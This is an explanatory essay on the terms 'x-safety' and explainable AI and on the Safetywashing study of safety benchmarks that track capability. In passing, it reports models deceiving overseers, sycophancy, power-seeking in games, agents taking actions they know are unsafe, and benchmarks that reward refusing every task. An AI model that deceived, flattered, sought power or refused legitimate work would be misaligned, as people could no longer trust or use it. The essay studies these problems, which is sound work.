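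*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), an account by participants in DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program, stresses that the explanations had to make sense to users as well as developers. The program therefore included experiments to test whether the explanations helped. However, *XAI for Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that "XAI" has no universally agreed technical definition, so some disputes about whether a project counts as XAI have no correct answer.

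### What else the letter can mean

The "x" in "x-safety" could also suggest xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that developed the chatbot Grok. Musk also bought Twitter and renamed it X, and "X safety" could easily refer to the network's Safety account, which posts about abuse and moderation. People also use "X" as a placeholder. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing*, complaining about empty claims, wrote that it will always be cheaper to market yourself as X than to do X. A reader used to this convention could take "x-safety" to mean any kind of safety, such as food safety or road safety.

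The hyphen and lowercase "x" help distinguish "x-safety" from "XAI" in writing, but they are lost in speech and many search engines ignore them. Someone who hears a lecture announced as "X AI safety" could expect a talk about extinction, the safety benefits of explanations, or Grok, the chatbot made by the company xAI.

Context would usually correct the mistake, because few people could read a page about human extinction and think it was about loan software. A title, job advertisement or budget line gives less context, and a foundation officer with a hundred applications may read little more than the title of each.

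How often people confuse "x-safety" with explainable AI (XAI) is unknown, and surveys have measured other things. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans who were aware of existential risk from AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent in the last of four surveys. That last survey had only 300 participants, and the researchers called their method rough. It also measured whether Americans had heard of the danger, not whether they knew what "x-safety" means. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines why some AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent and others near zero. Experts can disagree that much about the danger and still agree on what "x-safety" means. The claim that people will confuse x-safety with XAI is therefore an inference from the similar spelling and the overlapping work.

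### Four projects

Existential safety and explainable AI are easier to tell apart as ideas than by their abbreviations, "x-safety" and "XAI". Explainable AI is a kind of method and existential safety is a purpose, so a project can use explainable AI for existential safety, just as a doctor can use surgery to treat cancer.

A bank that explains why its AI system refused a loan is doing explainable AI. The explanation is meant to help the applicant correct an error or apply again later, not to prevent extinction. The bank could still contrive a link to x-safety by claiming to build habits that society will need when AI runs the economy, since *ARCHES* allows that today's transparency problems might become matters of survival. But almost any AI developer could make a similar claim, and if that were enough, "x-safety" would soon cover as much as "AI safety" does.

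Suppose governments agree to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model, because they fear that larger models could escape human control. This is work on existential safety, but it doesn't require explaining any model's output, since an inspector could enforce the limit by counting chips and reading electricity meters. If the governments wanted the same limit only to save electricity, it would be neither x-safety nor XAI.

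Researchers who look inside a model for signs of deception may be doing both x-safety and explainable AI. They might record the model's internal activity while it gives true answers and while it gives false answers on instruction, then train a detector to tell the two apart. If the detector also works on lies the model was not told to tell, developers could use it to catch a model that hides its plans. This work counts as explainable AI if the term covers anything that helps people understand a model, but not if it requires an explanation that an ordinary user can follow, since the detector only gives engineers a warning.

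Critch and Krueger thought the two fields overlapped. "Transparency and explainability" is the first research direction in *ARCHES*, and the discussion of it cites van Lent's paper on the Army game. They argued that developers should understand a powerful system well enough to know it is safe before releasing it. They also warned that explanations should inform people, not merely convince them. A developer who rewards a system for convincing explanations trains it to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake. An explanation that satisfies a loan applicant could be dangerous in a system capable of taking over a power grid.

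The agenda also warns that better tools for understanding AI might let engineers build much more complex systems than they could otherwise manage, and that the tools might then fail on the most dangerous ones. Work aimed at existential safety can therefore increase the risk. The label "x-safety" describes the aim of the research, so whether the research succeeds has to be assessed separately.

A technique that trains models twice as fast belongs to neither x-safety nor explainable AI. Its inventors might say that it leaves developers more time for safety tests, but developers could equally use the time to train a larger model. This argument confuses safety with general capability, not with explanation, so clearer names for the two fields would not expose the mistake.

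### Who does the work

If the people who worry about extinction and the people who explain AI decisions belonged to separate communities, a reader could often guess a project's purpose from its authors. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) examines part of this division by comparing two groups that study the inside of language models, one from academic research on language processing and one that calls its work "mechanistic interpretability".

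The researcher Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in 2020. He was working on image recognition, where researchers usually explained a network's decision by highlighting the pixels that influenced it most. This is a typical method of explainable AI, and many researchers had begun to doubt it. Olah was trying to work out the steps of a network's computation, and he wanted a different name partly so that his work wouldn't be confused with pixel highlighting.

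A language model that reads "ABABA" predicts that "B" comes next. A highlighting method would mark the earlier letters that affected the prediction. Mechanistic researchers, by contrast, identified the parts of the model that locate a previous "A" and the parts that retrieve the letter after it, which is one of their best-known findings. They can test such an account by interfering with those parts and checking whether the prediction changes.

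When Olah's colleagues moved to language models in 2021, they entered a field where academics had been doing similar work since about 2016. Many newcomers came from outside the field, drawn by the argument that language models threatened humanity and that understanding them might reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs, in chat groups and on forums such as LessWrong. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Academics complained that the newcomers were reinventing old methods, though many academics did not know about the work posted on the forums.

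The technical difference soon faded. Saphra and Wiegreffe found people using "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- research that finds the causes of a model's output inside the model
- any research on the inside of a model
- anything by members of the newer community
- all interpretability research

A popular guide to the field classified one technique as mechanistic but excluded the paper it credited with that technique. The newer community even went back to a form of highlighting, the method Olah had wanted to leave behind. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas remarked that the distinction seemed to lie mainly in "the authors' social network".

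This history is good evidence that similar methods can serve different motives, but weaker evidence of how large the divide is. Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers into the two groups partly by the authors' connections and background, so they had already assumed a social division. They also covered only language models, while explainable AI includes much work on loans, medical scans and other subjects that neither group studies.

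Later surveys describe the groups as merging. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, places highlighting methods and mechanistic methods in one family of interpretability research. It says that AI safety still motivates much mechanistic work, but that it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the failures that matter most.

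*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) goes further and describes the two communities as "united by the same goal: AI safety". This may be right if "AI safety" means preventing any harm from AI. But a reader who takes it to mean preventing extinction would be misled about the older group, whose members, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, are motivated by curiosity, social responsibility and a wish for better tools. The broad term causes this confusion, since the claim would have been easy to recognize as wrong if it had said "existential safety" instead.

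Literature searches can also mix the groups. *AI safety* (2020), which counted publications by topic, searched separately for explainability and interpretability but not for existential risk. It counted papers on "existential risk" and "AI" under AI ethics, so its categories would give a poor estimate of spending on existential safety.

Such mistakes matter because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the boundaries of a discipline help determine whom the public regards as an expert and invites to political discussions. A parliamentary committee that wanted advice on the risk of losing control of AI might invite a specialist in explaining credit scores, who could be excellent in that field but have no view on the committee's question.

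### Safety and explanation in policy documents

Official documents usually keep safety and explanation apart. *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023) summarizes four principles for explainable AI that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed in 2021. A system should give a reason for each output, the user should be able to understand that reason, and the reason should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, or when it is confident enough in its answer. This last principle is as much about safety as about explanation, since it would stop a medical program from guessing about a disease it had never encountered.

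NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI, lists "safe" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. Its idea of safety is close to the engineering definition that Fearnley and Habli use. The framework also advises organizations to stop developing or using a system that presents catastrophic risks, but it does not treat extinction separately.

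The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, separates two of the projects described above. It gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that high-risk AI systems, such as software that assesses creditworthiness, help to make about them. Other rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Act does not forbid crossing this threshold, but doing so brings duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

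A lawyer is therefore unlikely to confuse the explanation given to a loan applicant with the rules for the largest models. Existential safety is harder to find in these texts. In the Act, "systemic risk" includes serious harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and humanity would survive most such harms. A company that complies with the rules on systemic risk can say so, but it should not claim to have met a legal standard for existential safety.

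### Other names for the same concern

One alternative to "x-safety" is "AGI safety", which a commenter favored in a reply to Critch's proposal. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The commenter conceded that this name does not immediately convey how much is at stake. Another supporter called it plausibly the least bad option, and worried that researchers might build something safe but useless and argue that it counted as an AGI.

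*ARCHES* gives a stronger reason to avoid the term "AGI safety", because Critch and Krueger argued that AI could cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. They imagined automated companies that gradually replace human ones in mining, manufacturing and finance until the economy no longer needs people. No single system would have to be generally intelligent, and no one would have decided to deploy the whole network of companies. Humanity could die out if these companies then used up resources people need to live, or polluted the environment beyond what people could survive. Researchers working on "AGI safety" might never examine this case.

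Some object to the word "safety" itself. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* observes that existing AI systems are already safe in the sense that they won't destroy the world, and that the hard part is building one that is both safe and powerful enough to matter. It also argues that the word attracts people who would refuse any risk, however large the benefit. A pocket calculator is existentially safe too, so adding "existential" does not answer either objection.

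"Existential" has its own disadvantage when it comes to persuading the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people react badly to being told about existential risk, and that prominent warnings have done little to increase public interest in regulating AI. But research funders can still learn exactly what a project is for from a term that doesn't persuade voters, so an organization might reasonably use "existential safety" in a grant application and something more concrete in a leaflet.

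"AI notkilleveryoneism" is a half-joking name used among people who worry about human extinction from AI. Its meaning is clear without a definition, and it would be hard to apply to work on offensive language. However, it would seem too informal for a government institution to use.

| Name | Clarity to a newcomer | What it covers | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential safety | Clear after a short definition, though "existential" can suggest philosophy | Extinction and, in some definitions, equally bad outcomes | Advertise a small team as proof that the whole company is careful |
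| X-safety | Unclear unless the reader knows "x-risk" | The same as existential safety | Benefit from confusion with XAI or with safety in general |
| AGI safety | Depends on a disputed definition of AGI | Any harm from very general systems, but not extinction caused by simpler ones | Call a harmless system an AGI and announce success |
| Large-scale risk | Clear | Any widespread harm, including unemployment | Present work on a common but mild harm as work on the worst one |
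| Catastrophic risk | Clear, except for how bad a catastrophe must be | Disasters that humanity would survive, as well as extinction | Choose a threshold that suits the results |
| AI notkilleveryoneism | Very clear | The death of everyone | Dismiss the concern because the name sounds silly |

"Existential safety" is the best of these terms for technical writing, provided it is defined at first use and the definition mentions extinction. "X-safety" is a convenient abbreviation after that, as "XAI" is once "explainable AI" has been spelled out. Neither abbreviation belongs in a headline for the general public.

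### What happens when a name becomes valuable

A better name would prevent some honest misunderstandings, but it would do less to stop people who benefit from misusing it, and they would benefit more as the name gained respect. *Beware safety-washing* recommended the term "x-safety", and a commenter on the post complained of "existential safety washing". The commenter thought the x-safety teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had placated people who feared extinction while the companies kept building the systems those people feared. The commenter offered no evidence about what the teams achieved, but the complaint makes sense even if every team member worked on existential safety, because outsiders could still draw the wrong conclusions about the rest of the company.

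The meaning of a technical term can broaden quickly when using it brings rewards, as happened with "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities connected with effective altruism have given millions of dollars for such research, and that students want to work on it. Academics who had been doing similar work for years began to use the term too. They were not necessarily misleading anyone, since much of their work fit the original definition, but about four years after Olah introduced the term, it no longer distinguished one kind of research from another.

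Another commenter on *Beware safety-washing* had studied Fair Trade, the movement that certifies goods from farmers who receive better terms. The commenter reported that large companies' involvement seemed to have weakened its standards and produced many competing certificates of little value. The label "x-safety" has less protection than Fair Trade, which had inspectors, because anyone can use it without permission.

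The X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers who claim to reduce existential risk, is an attempt to make the label harder to misuse. Readers of Scholl's post disagreed about it. One critic thought that authors could find some far-fetched way in which almost any AI paper reduces the risk. The critic had spent about two years on a platform for forecasting AI developments and had given it up as unimportant for alignment, and so was unconvinced by a sheet that presented forecasting as a contribution to existential safety. The critic also feared that if such sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something.

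A defender, who worked for one of the sheet's creators, replied that researchers already make these claims in conversation and in funding applications, where they can adjust them to each listener. A written answer gives critics something fixed to attack. The defender did not want every conference to require the sheet, but thought it reasonable to ask for one from anyone applying for AI safety funding. However, researchers can show that their work does more than advance capabilities only if they can measure the difference.

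## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

AI researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks test general skills such as mathematics, and others are meant to test safety. A developer whose new model scores higher on a safety benchmark can announce that the model is safer, but this is misleading if any more capable model would also have scored higher.

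Suppose a developer's old model scored 65 out of 100 on a safety benchmark and its new model scores 75. If other models with the same general ability as the new one also score about 75, the ten-point gain came with the increase in general ability. If they score about 65, the developer has made differential safety progress. To tell these cases apart, an outsider has to know how closely benchmark scores follow general ability.

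*Safetywashing* (2024) measured this for many popular benchmarks. Its authors are Richard Ren, Steven Basart and ten colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The preprint, first posted in July 2024, draws stronger conclusions than the version published that December by NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

### How the study worked

The preprint covers 26 chat models and 27 base models, all publicly downloadable. Base models only continue text, while chat models are further trained to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. This training can change a model's scores on safety tests, so the researchers analyzed the two groups separately.

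They began with twelve tests of general ability, including school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and questions about everyday physical situations. They put the scores in a table, A, with a row for each of the n models and a column for each of the m tests. Then they normalized each column so that its average was 0 and its variance 1:

A<sub>ij</sub> = (score of model i on test j − average score on test j) / standard deviation of scores on test j

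An entry of 1 therefore means the model did one standard deviation better than average on that test. Without this step, tests with more widely spread scores would count more.

The next task was to turn each row into a single number. A plain average would have counted every test equally, but Ren and colleagues gave more weight to tests whose results agreed with those of the other tests. They calculated the correlation between every pair of tests, which gave a square table, C, with m rows and m columns. The weights, v, are the first principal component of the scores. They satisfy the equation

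Cv = λv

for the largest possible value of λ. Each model's capabilities score is then its row of normalized results multiplied by these weights:

s = Av

The fraction λ/m shows how much of the variation between models this one number captures.

In an example with three tests, results in mathematics and medicine have a correlation of 0.8, and results in reading have a correlation of 0.4 with each of them. The largest λ is about 2.09, so the first component captures 2.09/3, or 70 percent, of the variation. The weights are about 0.63 for mathematics, 0.63 for medicine and 0.46 for reading. A model that is one standard deviation above average on all three gets a capabilities score of 0.63 + 0.63 + 0.46 = 1.72.

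In the preprint, the first component captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. A model that was good at medical questions was usually good at mathematics too, so one number describes general ability fairly well. This score also followed the amount of training computation very closely.

Finally, the researchers ran the models on each safety benchmark and calculated its capabilities correlation, which is the Spearman correlation between the capabilities scores and the safety scores. Spearman's method compares ranks. If no two models tie, the formula is

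ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's rank for capability and its rank for safety. Suppose five models have the same order on both lists, except that the third and fourth change places. Two of the differences are 1 and the others are 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. If the safest model were the least capable, the next safest the next least capable, and so on, ρ would be −100%.

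A correlation above 40% counts as high in the preprint, which is a low threshold. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two rankings have in common, which is only 16% for a correlation of 40% and 67% for one of 82%.

### What the study found

The table gives some of the preprint's results for chat models. Higher scores are supposed to mean safer models, so a positive correlation means that more capable models looked safer.

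| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages of text | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | True answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good replies in a conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
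| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions about people of different ages, sexes and races | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| HarmBench jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around a model's refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

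About half of the benchmarks had high correlations, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post in which the researchers summarized their results. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that methods able to use more computation eventually beat cleverer methods that cannot. Ren and his colleagues similarly argued that safety researchers should work on the problems that larger models will not solve by themselves.

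The correlations often depended on whether a test measured what a model knew or how it tended to behave. ETHICS tests whether a model recognizes moral considerations, which it can do without acting on them. The sycophancy test measures how a model responds when a user has an opinion, and more capable models did worse on it.

Even among tests of adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs chosen to cause mistakes, some correlated with general capabilities and others did not. ANLI consists of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, which its makers selected because they fooled the best language models of the time. For newer models it is mostly a hard test, and its correlation with capabilities was 81.5%. Another benchmark added typos and irrelevant sentences to ordinary language tests. Its correlation was 65.5%, hardly different from the 61.7% for the ordinary tests.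 But greater ability did not remove the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit.

Image classifiers showed the same split. Scores on photographs that had confused older classifiers had a 97.9% correlation with general capability, because better classifiers recognized the photographs. The correlation was −41.8% when the researchers calculated tiny changes to an image to mislead the specific classifier being tested.

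BBQ, a test of bias, has two parts. A passage might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them is bad with computers. In the ambiguous part, the passage lacks the information needed to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In the disambiguated part, the passage gives the answer, so the question largely tests reading comprehension. This second part had a correlation of 76.8%. BBQ's creators included it as a comparison for the first part, and the preprint criticizes Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety result.

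Training can also change how capability relates to safety. *Safetywashing* reports that the correlation between capability and safety on a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks was −25% among base models and 55% among chat models. A more capable base model gives an attacker more help. After refusal training, the more capable models were better at recognizing what they should refuse.

### Why the weapons result is negative

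WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. The study scored it in reverse, so a model that answers 70 percent of the questions correctly gets a safety score of 30. A model that guesses at random among the four options gets about 75.

The −87.5% correlation for biology would have been +87.5% if the researchers had counted correct answers instead of wrong ones, so WMDP follows capability as closely as the ethics exam does. The conference version also compared WMDP with general knowledge alone and found correlations between −93% and −96%. This is unsurprising, since a model that has learned a lot of biology has also learned about pathogens.

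The preprint concludes that WMDP is hard to use for safetywashing, because a developer cannot improve the score by making a model more capable. Removing dangerous knowledge can improve the score, and doing so while the model's other abilities stay the same is differential progress. But WMDP measures only one way a model can be dangerous. A model might know how to make a pathogen but reliably refuse to explain it, and it would get no credit for refusing under the reversed score.

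*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses a similar comparison to argue that safety tests involve value judgements that ordinary tests do not. GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, an early model that could barely write a coherent page, because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon. But GPT-5 is also more likely to understand and follow instructions. Whether greater capability makes a model safer overall depends on how much weight someone gives each effect.

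### A score that mixes accuracy with calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains on 70 percent of such days. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to check a system's answer.

One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

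Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. Its Brier score is

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

Model B is right 90% of the time and always states 100% confidence. Its score is

0.9 × (1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (1 − 0)² = 0 + 0.10 = 0.10

Model B scores better than model A but is worse calibrated. Model A's confidence exactly matches its accuracy, while model B assigns 100% confidence to its answers and gets one in ten wrong.

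This is because the Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term. The calibration term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0 for model A and (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for model B. The refinement term in this example is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.24 for model A and 0.09 for model B. Model B's higher accuracy therefore outweighs its overconfidence.

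The preprint found the same thing in real models. Across chat models, the Brier score, reversed so that higher was better, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on the same questions. The correlation was only 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error, which leaves out the refinement term. A company that advertised a better Brier score as progress on calibration might therefore be reporting only that its model gets more answers right. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, since neither method has to change how many answers are right.

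One such method, temperature tuning, makes a model more or less confident without changing which answer it prefers. In the conference version, it cut the average calibration error from 39% to 18% and helped weak and strong models about equally, which makes it a small but clear case of differential safety progress.

### Differences between the two versions

Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether the effort spent on new benchmarks was wasteful in a paper that the conference program listed as *Quantifying the Bitter Lesson*. The abstract that NeurIPS published under the title *Safetywashing* omits this question, and some of the methods and results also differ.

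| | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and base models | 26 and 27 | 22 and 24 |
| Variation captured, chat and base | 70.8% and 78.3% | 71% and 72% |
| ETHICS | 82.2% | 80% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 81.2% | 83% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% | −73% |
| BBQ, ambiguous part | −37.3% | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power-seeking | −46.1% | 46% |
| GPQA | Safety benchmark | Capability benchmark |

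The largest correlations hardly changed between the preprint and the conference version, but two of the smaller ones changed sign. MACHIAVELLI is a set of text adventure games in which a player can pursue power or harm other characters. The preprint reports that more capable chat models seek more power in these games, but the conference version reports that they seek less. The correlations are almost the same size, so the most likely explanation is that the researchers reversed the scoring. Neither result is usable as evidence about power-seeking until the correct direction is known.

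GPQA's change of category is more revealing. The preprint treats it as a test for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to judge unaided, because the GPQA paper proposed it for such experiments. The conference version uses it to calculate the capabilities score. Both uses are reasonable, but they show that the claim about "half of safety benchmarks" depends on which benchmarks the researchers counted as safety benchmarks. QuALITY is a reading test and MT-Bench measures the quality of a chatbot's replies, so more capable models unsurprisingly do better on both.

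In the conference version, Ren and colleagues also checked how much the capabilities scores depended on the choice of tests by leaving out one test at a time and recalculating the scores. No single test had more than a small effect on the base models' scores, and only one had a medium effect on the chat models'. The kind of ability tested mattered more. TruthfulQA had a correlation of 86% with tests of knowledge but only 61% with tests of mathematics, which suggests that avoiding misconceptions depends heavily on knowing facts.

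### Three sources of safetywashing

The preprint names three ways in which capability work comes to count as safety work.

People often assume that research is about safety if it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher, even when the same work by other authors would have looked like an ordinary capabilities paper. The preprint's main example is scalable oversight, which is popular with safety researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Much of this work measured success by accuracy on tests such as GPQA and QuALITY, and the term "scalable oversight" increasingly covers methods for making models better at mathematics.

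Safetywashing can also occur in public relations and grant applications. A company under pressure from the public or regulators can report a safety benchmark that its new model was bound to do well on, and a researcher can describe a general improvement as a safety improvement when applying to a safety funder.

The correlations show that these things could easily happen, but not how often they do. The study did not compare grant applications with the resulting papers, or check whether companies preferred to publicize the benchmarks with the highest correlations. Both checks are feasible. For example, a researcher could collect the safety results from fifty model announcements and see whether tests like TruthfulQA appeared more often than tests like those for sycophancy. Until someone does this work, the three sources are plausible explanations from people who know the field well.

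### What a correlation can support

A correlation across models does not show what caused the scores to rise together. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have more safety training. If the safety training raised their scores on a safety benchmark, those scores would still correlate highly with capability, and a critic would wrongly conclude that the benchmark measured only capability. The commenter added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models with strong safety training.

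One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not evidence of causation and depend on the choice of models and tests. But the researcher defended them as a practical starting point for predicting which problems will remain as models improve, and thought they made most sense among models with the same kind of training, or even from the same family. Limiting comparisons to such models would remove much of the confusion between capability and safety training, but it would also leave very few models to compare.

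Even if the 26 models were independent, there would be too few to estimate the correlations precisely. A standard approximation would put the uncertainty range for a correlation of 82.2% at about 64% to 92%. For the −31.4% correlation that the preprint found for jailbreaks written by people, the range would be about −63% to +8%, so the data can't show whether more capable chat models resisted these jailbreaks less well or equally well. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the models were not independent. Eight were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, and models from one family are likely to share weaknesses.

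Ranks also hide the size of a difference. If five models, ordered from least to most capable, score 70.1, 70.2, 70.3, 70.4 and 70.5 on a safety benchmark, the correlation is 100%. But no company would advertise an improvement of 0.1, and a safety method that added ten points would stand out. Another commenter on the post suggested reporting how much scores vary between models alongside the correlation. A researcher on the project agreed that this would have been a more natural way to explain why some benchmarks with high correlations are hard to misuse.

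A property may matter for safety even if it really does correlate highly with general capabilities. A medical chatbot that gives fewer wrong doses is safer for patients, whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger training run. If it came from the larger training run, the company can still truthfully say that the new model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but crediting its safety research would be safetywashing. So would concluding that the model is safer in every way, since the same training may have taught it more about poisons.

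In the conference version, the researchers accept much of this. They call a strong correlation with capability a good outcome for a meaningful safety measure, because scaling may then solve most of the problem, but they warn that some problems will shrink without disappearing. They limit their criticism to benchmarks on which people try to raise the score. They exempt diagnostic tests, which check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and are useful even if capability predicts the result perfectly.

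Funders may still have reason to support work on some problems that larger models are likely to solve, because people use today's models. A better model in two years won't help a patient who receives a wrong dose this year. The argument for leaving such problems to capabilities researchers is strongest when the harm is in the future and the better model is certain to arrive before it.

A low correlation is even weaker evidence that a benchmark measures safety. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero but measure nothing. If almost every model gets full marks, the small remaining differences may be due to chance, which is why the preprint sets aside MoralChoice, a test of moral beliefs on which most models scored around 100%. The conference version acknowledges that a flawed dataset can produce a low correlation. To show that a test measures safety, researchers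 also need evidence that models with better scores cause less harm in use.

### The verdict on alignment theory

The preprint's most contentious conclusion is that alignment theory has been a counterproductive guide for safety research on machine learning. In the forum post, the researchers explained that by "alignment theory" they meant abstract, often multi-step arguments about how AI systems will behave and which problems therefore deserve work. They did not mean all philosophical work on AI, and they praised early theorists for the idea of corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. They objected that the abstract arguments were bad at predicting the correlations.

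For most topics, the preprint lists "dubious" arguments for and against working on the problem, then reports how closely safety benchmark scores correlate with general capabilities. On robustness, one argument is that a superintelligent system would not fall for simple tricks, so the problem will solve itself. Another is that attackers improve along with defenders, so it won't. The correlations were high for the older tests and low for jailbreaks, and neither argument gave reason to expect this difference.

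The lists of arguments are a fair illustration of how plausible arguments can point both ways, but they are a poor test of alignment theory. Dan Hendrycks, the paper's last author, wrote them himself, and they include arguments that few theorists would regard as their best. Many of the arguments are about whether a problem is important, which a correlation cannot settle. The results also support some of the intuitive arguments. One of the "dubious" arguments is that truthfulness is just another word for accuracy, and the TruthfulQA result supports it. For weapons knowledge, the preprint omits the arguments because the correlation will obviously be negative, an intuitive prediction that was correct.

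A better test would collect predictions that theorists wrote down before anyone measured the correlations, and compare them with other researchers' predictions or with a simple rule such as "larger models do better at everything". Even this test would cover only existing models, while much of alignment theory concerns systems that can plan well enough to resist control. The models in this study were far too weak to test that part of the theory.

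The correlations are good evidence for the more modest conclusion that researchers who think a benchmark measures something other than capability should check whether it does. Intuition about this is unreliable, and checking takes little work.

### Results from newer models

Correlations can change as models improve. In a footnote to their post, the researchers wrote that TruthfulQA had appeared less closely related to scale among weaker models, and they thought the same might happen with sycophancy. If so, sycophancy, which grew worse with capability in 2024, could later start to improve. The models they studied date from 2024 or earlier. They tested the capabilities of GPT-4o, the only leading commercial model in the paper, but did not include it in the safety analysis.

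More recent work has examined agents, AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in several steps. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested whether benchmarks for agent safety measure anything besides capability. In its original set of 21 models, the correlation between capability and a measure of misalignment was −0.45. Among 19 models added later, it was 0.07, and in the full set of 40 it was −0.16. Within the added models, the correlation was 0.54 for six and 0.01 for the other 13.

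These changes support the commenter who warned that the results depend on which models a researcher includes. A critic who stopped at 21 models could have reported a moderate correlation that almost vanished once a few more were added. The paper also found that models from different organizations differed in safety even when they had similar scores on tests of general ability. Within organizations, the correlations between capability and safety were positive in some cases and negative in others, and averaged close to zero. These results are consistent with safety depending partly on how a company trains its models, although companies differ in many other ways too.

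Some of the tests are also too easy for newer models. On one measure of resistance to jailbreaks, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so it could not show which of them was safest. The agent benchmarks also did not agree well with one another. One of them, AgentHarm, predicted resistance to jailbreaks fairly well, while two others added no significant information. A company could advertise a good score on one "agent safety" test while doing badly on another.

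*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks of agents' behavior. In several, agents recognized an action as unsafe and took it anyway. This supports the 2024 paper's distinction between knowledge and behavior, since an agent could do well on a written safety test and still do damage. Several also provided preliminary evidence that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more when acting alone. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 scored safety without scoring how well the agent did its job. An agent that refused every task might score very well on these, so a developer could raise an agent's score by making it less useful.

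These studies confirm that some safety tests measure more than capability. But they used different models and tests from those in *Safetywashing*, so they are not replications of its correlations.

### Reporting correlations or explaining the work

*Safetywashing* recommends that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation. A few benchmarks had already been published with this information, including RuLES, which tests whether models follow simple rules. The paper also recommends choosing benchmarks with low correlations and then developing methods that raise them. A low correlation identifies a problem that larger models won't solve with existing methods. A successful method makes future models improve on that problem as they become more capable. Training with human feedback had this effect on offensive language.

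Reporting a benchmark's correlation with capabilities takes little effort once the capabilities scores are available, and other people can repeat the calculation. But a benchmark's creator can choose models that give a low correlation, and readers may take a low correlation as proof that the benchmark is good. A fixed public list of models would help with the first problem, especially if researchers also reported the range of uncertainty and the results within each model family.

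Rules about how to use a benchmark, such as comparing safety methods on the same model so that capability cannot explain the difference, are weaker protection than controls built into the benchmark. The preprint observes that researchers tend to drop these rules once a benchmark becomes popular and everyone wants a higher score. For example, early measures of how well image classifiers handle blurred or damaged pictures adjusted for general ability, but later work moved to measures that did not. The preprint therefore prefers measures with a built-in control, such as calibration error, to those without one, such as the Brier score.

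The other remedy is the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire that Hendrycks proposed in 2022 with Mantas Mazeika, who also worked on *Safetywashing*. Critics feared that filling it in would become a formality, since almost any project can give some account of how it helps prevent extinction. Defenders thought that a written account would at least give critics something to dispute.

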